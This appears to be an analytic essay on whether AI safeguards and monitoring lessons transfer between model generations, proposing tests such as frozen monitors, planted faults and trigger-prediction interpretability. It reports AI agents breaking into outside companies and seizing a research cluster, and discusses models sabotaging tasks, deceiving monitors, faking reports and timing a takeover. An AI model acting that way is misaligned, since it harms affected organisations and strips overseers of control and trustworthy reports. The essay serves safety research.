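The figures are rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, used public information, and may have listed the same person under several headings. The review also leaves out misuse, standards, highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, so most of what Anthropic's 150 engineers did would not appear in it. None of the counts covers the staff who answer alerts or decide whether to stop a run.

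The two claims about neglect therefore hardly conflict. Wentworth can point to more than 500 people who train models to behave better, and Nguyen and Barnett can point to a few dozen who work on theory, but neither figure measures whether companies have enough people running their safeguards. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes this work as the job of the company's Safeguards organisation, which builds deployment infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms in place and maintains the rules for users. A large organisation can still leave gaps, however.

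Safety also remains a small part of the industry. Arb Research puts safety teams at less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large AI developers, and less than 1 per cent at one of them. Spending figures are harder to find, and Anthropic's estimate of the computing power it uses for safety covers all kinds of safety research. Operational and theoretical work could both be neglected compared with work on making models more capable.

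Work isn't worth doing just because few people do it. In the discussion under *PSA*, some commenters doubted that theory gets far without experiments, and pointed out that people built steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics and canned food about 50 years before germ theory. Another replied that understanding lets people succeed on the first attempt, since someone who has never heard of germs might not think to boil the can. One commenter thought theory without testing probably wouldn't work but preferred it to testing on a superintelligence, which would require building one first.

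Outsiders who want to contribute to operational work also depend on the AI companies. An outside researcher can design a better monitor, but only the company can deploy it. A commenter observed that the main companies have grown and now share less, so people elsewhere have less influence and limited access to the largest models.

### Multiplying two estimates

Two questions therefore determine how much extra operational work would reduce the risk from superhuman systems:

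value of extra work = chance that its lessons transfer × chance that it would otherwise go undone

A sceptic might put the chance of transfer at 0.05 and the chance that the work would otherwise go undone at 0.2. Multiplying these gives the work a value of 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that its lessons are certain to transfer and that nobody else would do it. A gradualist who puts the chances at 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30, thirty times as much. Their estimates differ by a factor of 12 on transfer but only 2.5 on neglect. Adopting the gradualist's estimate of neglect would raise the sceptic's value only to 0.025, while adopting the gradualist's estimate of transfer would raise it to 0.12.

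These numbers are invented, and two other people might disagree mostly about neglect. But the example shows why people may still disagree widely after debating whether companies can be trusted to do the work.

A single pair of estimates can also hide large differences between kinds of operational work. Suppose half of the work is fixing faults that customers complain about, with a chance of 0.1 on each question, and the other half is making sure that monitors cover every internal test, with a chance of 0.7 on each. The average chance is 0.4 for each question, which suggests a value of 0.16. Calculated separately, the values are 0.01 and 0.49, so the second kind is worth 49 times as much as the first. There is some reason to expect this pattern, because customers rarely see a company's internal tests, and a complete list of where its models run should stay useful when the models change.

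### Benefits without transfer, and the cost of false reassurance

Operational work can be worthwhile even if none of its lessons apply to superhuman systems. It prevents harm now, including break-ins at companies that never agreed to take part in a test. It can also make AI research assistants more trustworthy, which matters to anyone who expects to hand research over to them. It helps researchers too. Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that it expects one of its research groups to get rapid feedback on whether the group's methods work by working alongside Safeguards staff.

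Records of failures can also strengthen the case for slowing down. Anthropic connects the growing discussion of slower development with the summer's incidents. It says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI progress, and that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible. People who think no method of operating a superintelligence could contain it may still want good monitoring, because the failures it records can help persuade others to stop.

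But if good monitoring makes incidents rarer, executives and governments may also take that as permission to build stronger systems sooner. According to an argument that circulates among safety researchers, research that advances both alignment and capabilities does harm because capabilities are already ahead. The argument usually concerns training methods and interpretability, but it could apply equally to monitors that make an AI agent reliable enough to sell. One forum writer replied that giving up research that advances both would help very little if trial and error could never have worked, and would do considerable damage if it could.

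Both effects can go into the calculation. Suppose full transfer would be worth 100 points, the benefits that don't need transfer are worth 5, and false reassurance has a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 points of harm. Each side then multiplies its total by its estimate of neglect:

- The sceptic gets 0.2 × (5 + 5 − 10) = 0.
- The gradualist gets 0.5 × (60 + 5 − 10) = 27.5.

Without the two additions, the sceptic's figure would have been 1 point and the gradualist's 30. The additions barely change the gradualist's conclusion, but they make the sceptic's depend on how likely false reassurance is. If the chance is 5 per cent, the sceptic's figure is 1 point again, and at 15 per cent the work would do more harm than good. A sceptic therefore has more reason than a gradualist to care how companies describe their safeguards to the public, and whether they publish what those safeguards miss.

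## What evidence could settle the question

If companies published figures on what their safeguards miss, outsiders could start to check whether lessons from one model still apply to the next. The figures would be most useful if people on each side of the question had said beforehand which results would change their minds, as a few have.

### What would change people's minds

In the 2025 debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barak asked whether any evidence from current AI systems would change his critics' expectations. One commenter replied that developers' plans would look more plausible if AI systems had near-zero failure rates on safety tests, or if people completely understood how GPT-2 Small works. GPT-2 Small is the smallest version of GPT-2 and is tiny by current standards. Meeting either condition probably wouldn't change the commenter's overall view, because harder problems would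 remain.

One commenter warned against trying to drive failure rates to zero, because any reduction then looks like progress. Understanding GPT-2 Small is the better condition because developers can't meet it just by training a model to pass the tests, which can be enough to lower a failure rate.

Barak has also said what evidence would move him towards his critics, for example if AI systems crossed a threshold and began to behave completely strategically, or if a new method reached arbitrary levels of intelligence without more computing power. He doesn't believe that an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 AI chips, as in the book's story. He accepts that a technique may work less well at larger scale, but expects developers to see the decline. A commenter replied that many methods for improving capabilities reportedly work on small models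 and fail on large ones. Researchers could study how often this happens without using dangerous systems.

The member of the *AI 2027* team who debated Barak also said that if he expected AI systems to take over a developer's data centre and get caught, especially repeatedly, before any could succeed for good, he would think people had several chances to learn to control AIs that powerful. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, but that intrusion lasted a few hours during a test and falls well short of what he described.

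Someone else asked gradualists for the least worrying event they would expect to cause a pause in development. By the end of that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some work after their agents broke into outside companies, which partly answered the question. Such answers are more convincing when people give them in advance, because it is easy to decide afterwards that you expected the result.

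The two sides would also need to agree on which experiments matter. One forum commenter predicted that MIRI researchers would find almost any experiment less informative about alignment than the commenter would. But the commenter thought both would learn about the same amount from a small set of experiments, and offered to help pick candidates. Those experiments would be a sensible place to start.

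### Keeping the safeguards fixed

The most direct test of transfer is to apply one model's safeguards, unchanged, to later models. A developer would save the monitor it built for one model, along with its alert thresholds and the instructions for responding to alerts. It would then test this saved version on the next two models in a sealed environment, alongside the updated safeguards it relies on.

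To test whether a frozen monitor still works on later models, the developer would instruct each model to sabotage some of its tasks in ways of its own choosing. Replaying the first model's transcripts would show only that the monitor still recognises the first model. The developer would also have to hold the rate of false alarms steady, since a monitor can catch more sabotage just by flagging more work, and keep descriptions of the monitor out of the later models' training data.

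Here is an invented set of results:

| Share of sabotage caught | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen safeguards | 95 per cent | 85 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Updated safeguards | 95 per cent | 94 per cent | 92 per cent |

In this example the tool transfers fairly well for one step and badly for two, but the procedure for updating it still works. A developer that measured only the updated safeguards would see the reassuring results in the second row and might not realise how much depended on updating them in time. If staff started using the third model three months before the update was ready, the safeguards would catch 40 per cent of sabotage during those months.

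If the second row fell as quickly as the first, that would be strong evidence against the gradualist view. A sudden collapse in the first row, with no earlier decline, would also count against Barak's prediction.

### What 300 planted faults can show

A planted-fault test measures a monitor's miss rate more exactly, provided the faults are a fair sample. Suppose staff insert 300 independent faults and the monitor catches them all. If its true miss rate were *q*, the chance of this would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 1 per cent. The test therefore shows with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. The monitor would have to catch about 3,000 faults without a miss to lower that limit to 0.1 per cent.

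The result applies only to faults like the ones planted. If the 300 faults are 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and the monitor catches either all or none of the variations on an idea, the test amounts to ten trials. With no misses in ten trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Real failures may also include kinds that nobody thought to plant. If these make up a tenth of real failures and the monitor misses all of them, its overall miss rate is at least 10 per cent, however many drills it passes.

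Easy faults also make it harder to compare two models. A developer needs about 2,300 faults for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1 to 2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About 200 are enough to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. Developers who want early warning that a safeguard is weakening should therefore plant faults that it already misses fairly often.

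The drills should also measure how long it takes somebody to stop the system after a fault occurs. An average can hide the cases that matter most. If 99 drills take a minute each and one takes ten hours, the average is about seven minutes, but an agent could do a lot of damage in ten hours.

### Who finds the failures, and who predicted them

Drills can't show how a company handles failures that nobody planted. To track those, a developer could keep a public record of whether each serious failure was first found in testing, during monitored use or by an outsider. The events of 2026 suggest adding a category for failures found by later searches of old records, which is how Anthropic found its four breaches.

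If lessons are carrying over, testing and monitoring should find a growing share of failures before anyone outside the company does. The record would need to include totals as well as shares, because if outsiders found 2 of 20 failures one year and 2 of 4 the next, their share would rise from 10 to 50 per cent even though they had found no more failures. But a falling total could mean either that there were fewer failures or that people had found fewer of them.

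Predictions made before a model's release would test whether developers understand how failures change. Staff would list possible failures, give each a probability and lodge the list with somebody independent. After six months, an outside judge would decide which had occurred and score each prediction:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a failure occurred, a forecast of 80 per cent would score 0.04 and a forecast of 10 per cent would score 0.81. The staff should have to beat a simple rule that predicts the new model will fail in the same ways as the last one. That rule would have done badly on OpenAI's long-horizon model, whose persistence was new.

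A good record of predicting failures across several large jumps in capability would be stronger evidence for the gradualists than a good record of repairing them. A company can repair a failure without understanding it, but it is unlikely to keep predicting new kinds of failure by luck.

### Operators who are weaker than the system

All these tests can succeed while people still understand what their models are doing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers haven't really faced the problem of overseeing a smarter system yet. Another model's help is useful when transcripts get long, but people can still understand current models by directly reviewing what they do.

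Developers can imitate the problem of overseeing a superhuman system by using operators who are less capable than the model they oversee. They could put people who can't program, assisted by a model two generations old, in charge of a new coding model instructed to hide faults in its work. Experts who knew about the faults would count how many the operators found. By repeating this with stronger and weaker operators, developers could measure how quickly the share of faults found falls as the gap in ability grows, and whether better tools slow the fall.

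An exercise in which weak operators run a system and experts check their work resembles the real problem more closely than an ordinary drill does. But the experts still have to be able to judge the result, and a superhuman system might hide faults that neither they nor the operators could find. Another difference from the real problem is that someone supervising the operators can end the exercise.

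In a related test of its containment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, the company said in November 2026. This can show whether the containment holds against the current generation, if the models are really trying. Running last year's containment against this year's models would test whether containment that works for one generation also works for the next.

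The table infers what each position implies about the five tests, and the people who hold these positions may not agree with every entry.

| Test | If lessons carry over | If a superhuman system would defeat any regime | If AI systems take over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen safeguards | They weaken slowly, and updates restore them | They may hold for now, then fail when models start choosing actions to suit the gaps | Updates keep up only if AI systems make them |
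| Planted faults | Misses stay rare and delays get shorter | Good results on known faults mean little for unknown ones | AI monitors catch more than human reviewers |
| First discovery | Testing and monitoring find a growing share | Serious failures keep escaping both | AI investigators make most of the discoveries |
| Registered predictions | Staff beat the simple rule | Predictions fail at the jumps that matter most | AI forecasters beat the staff |
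| Weaker operators | Good tools make up for much of the gap | The catch rate falls steeply as the gap grows | Several small gaps are safer than one large gap |

### What developers and researchers already measure

Researchers have made some comparisons between generations of models, but many of them measure the models rather than fixed safeguards. One comparison, described on the *All Publications* page of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether recently released models had become less willing to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini models had worsened. The Gemini result is a reason not to assume that newer models are safer, but the comparison doesn't show whether an old monitor would catch the new models' misbehaviour. Anthropic's simulations of the Mythos 5 breach have the same limitation.

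Safety cases could be a good place to record such tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context. This matters because an argument that holds for one model in a sandbox may not hold for its successor on the internet. If the argument stated its assumptions about the model, reviewers could check which of them still held for the next model.

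In its September 2026 proposal on training documentation, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a company process. It required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so the requirements seem to have some effect.

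The people who judge this evidence mostly work for the company or oversee it. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee them. Such oversight could improve the decisions, but outsiders can't use a safety case to settle the question if they can't see the results behind it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability increases. If every company had to meet the same criteria at the same thresholds, the results would form a record of how well safeguards transfer.

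OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore get much better at evading monitors without crossing a threshold, unless other tests detected the change. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

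The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists what researchers still need to develop, including tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested, secure access for independent evaluators, and ways to verify oversight that people have handed to AI systems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the leading AI developers. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. A bad result on the tests described here might therefore show only that a company ignored a lesson, rather than that the lesson failed to transfer.

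Carlucci and colleagues call for companies to track whether their controls remain effective over time. They propose checking each requirement in a company's published safety plans against outside evidence and marking it as evidenced, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" then becomes a specific request for disclosure. For judging whether safety lessons transfer, the most useful disclosures would be the frozen safeguards' miss rates, false alarms and delays, and a list of what the company changed between models.

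### Why failure would count for more than success

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little evidence for the claim in its title. People are right to be suspicious of a view that no result could count against. But a lack of evidence weakens a claim only if the claim implies that the evidence should exist by now. The claim that an AI will turn on people once it can win doesn't imply that current models will try.

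The gradualist case is easier to weaken with evidence because it depends on lessons carrying over from one present-day model to the next. Suppose a gradualist gives a 90 per cent chance that a set of safeguards will transfer to the next model, and a sceptic gives 60 per cent. An onlooker who starts by giving each view a 50 per cent chance of being right should raise the gradualist's to 60 per cent if the safeguards transfer, and lower it to 20 per cent if they don't.

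If sceptics also expect safety lessons to transfer between current models, seeing them transfer gives an onlooker no reason to favour either side. Yudkowsky could take that position, since his argument is about the first system able to defeat humanity. But the sceptical case also includes claims about current models. If researchers could show from a model's internal workings that training had given it the goals its developers intended, they would undermine one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting disaster.

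Testers might try to get closer to the decisive case by convincing an AI that its chances of taking over are better than they are. In the commenter's example of an AI that gains a percentage point a day and acts at 23 per cent, inflating the AI's estimate by five points would lead it to make its attempt on day 18 instead of day 23. The testers would learn that it is willing to take over, but at an 18 per cent risk that it succeeds. Testing on day 1 would be far less dangerous, but they would have to inflate the estimate by 22 points, and the AI would be less likely to believe them.

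### Whether theory could bridge the gap

If developers can't safely test the decisive case, they could try to understand AI well enough to predict what would happen in it. A 2026 forum essay argues that uncertainty would remain under this and every other technical alignment plan, because experimenters and theorists alike are learning from a world without superintelligence and hoping that their solutions will work in a world that has it.

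The essay gives the example of Newton's theory of gravity, which didn't quite fit Mercury's orbit. Astronomers tried to rescue the theory by proposing an unseen planet called Vulcan, but the real explanation was general relativity, whose effects are larger close to the Sun. A theory with an excellent record had failed under more extreme conditions than it had been tested in. Astronomers could keep watching Mercury until somebody found a better theory, but developers might not get that chance with a superhuman system.

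The author recommends smaller increases in capability. Developers would test only models slightly more capable than the last, and ideally wouldn't train a new one until they could show that the current one was adequately aligned and understood why. They would also use weaker, trusted AI systems to limit the damage from failures. The author acknowledges that most of this would require much less competition between companies and countries, and so supports the gradualists' method but denies that they can use it properly at the present pace.

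In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, asks a narrower question, whether a very careful team could gradually turn a flawed AI into one that reliably accepts correction. The AI he imagines is roughly human-level and mostly accepts correction and shutdown, but has learned a flawed version of that attitude from flawed training examples. The team controls how many copies run, reads their reasoning and studies their internal workings. Harms thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail, but he doesn't think anyone can know that it would fail.

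Harms groups the dangers under three headings and gives a rough probability that each would ruin the attempt. He puts sudden jumps in capability at 25 per cent, deception at 50 per cent, and confusion about what the team is aiming for at 70 per cent. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is:

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

He offers this 11 per cent only tentatively, but the breakdown is useful for deciding what to test. If new evidence halved the risks from deception and confusion, the chance of success would rise to about 37 per cent, whereas eliminating the risk of sudden jumps would raise it only to 15 per cent.

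A critic, apparently Wentworth, doubts that the team could gather such evidence. Harms expects the AI to search its own mind for schemes and report them, but training can reward only what the AI produces, so it may learn to write convincing reports without searching. The critic also thinks that people who use something easy to observe as a guide to something hidden usually misunderstand how the two are related. They may be as likely to revise their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one, and would do better to ignore the observation.

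Harms compares the problem to finding out whether a student understands algebra. A teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence of understanding. He accepts that learning what an agent wants is harder, especially when it knows someone is watching. His argument is persuasive for abilities, since a student who can't do algebra will eventually get something wrong, but it is weaker for motives, because an AI that wants to look trustworthy can give the same answers as a trustworthy one.

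The critic's objection therefore weakens tests of a model's character more than tests of safeguards. When staff plant a fault and the monitor catches it, they directly observe what they wanted to measure, though only for that fault. They have to infer a model's motives from its answers, even if it passes an honesty test.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might make those inferences more reliable. One group of researchers could train a model to behave differently under a secret condition. A second group would examine the model's internals without running it under that condition, then predict what it would do. The first group would supply the condition and see whether the prediction was right. Repeating this with different conditions and larger models would test the ability to predict behaviour in a situation that nobody has observed, which the decisive case requires.

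Even a perfect record would cover only tendencies that people had planted, and those that arise naturally may look different inside the model. Researchers could partly address this by also predicting behaviour that nobody had trained for, then checking the predictions in safe settings. They would still be assuming that a superhuman system's internal workings were similar enough to those they had studied for the same method to work.
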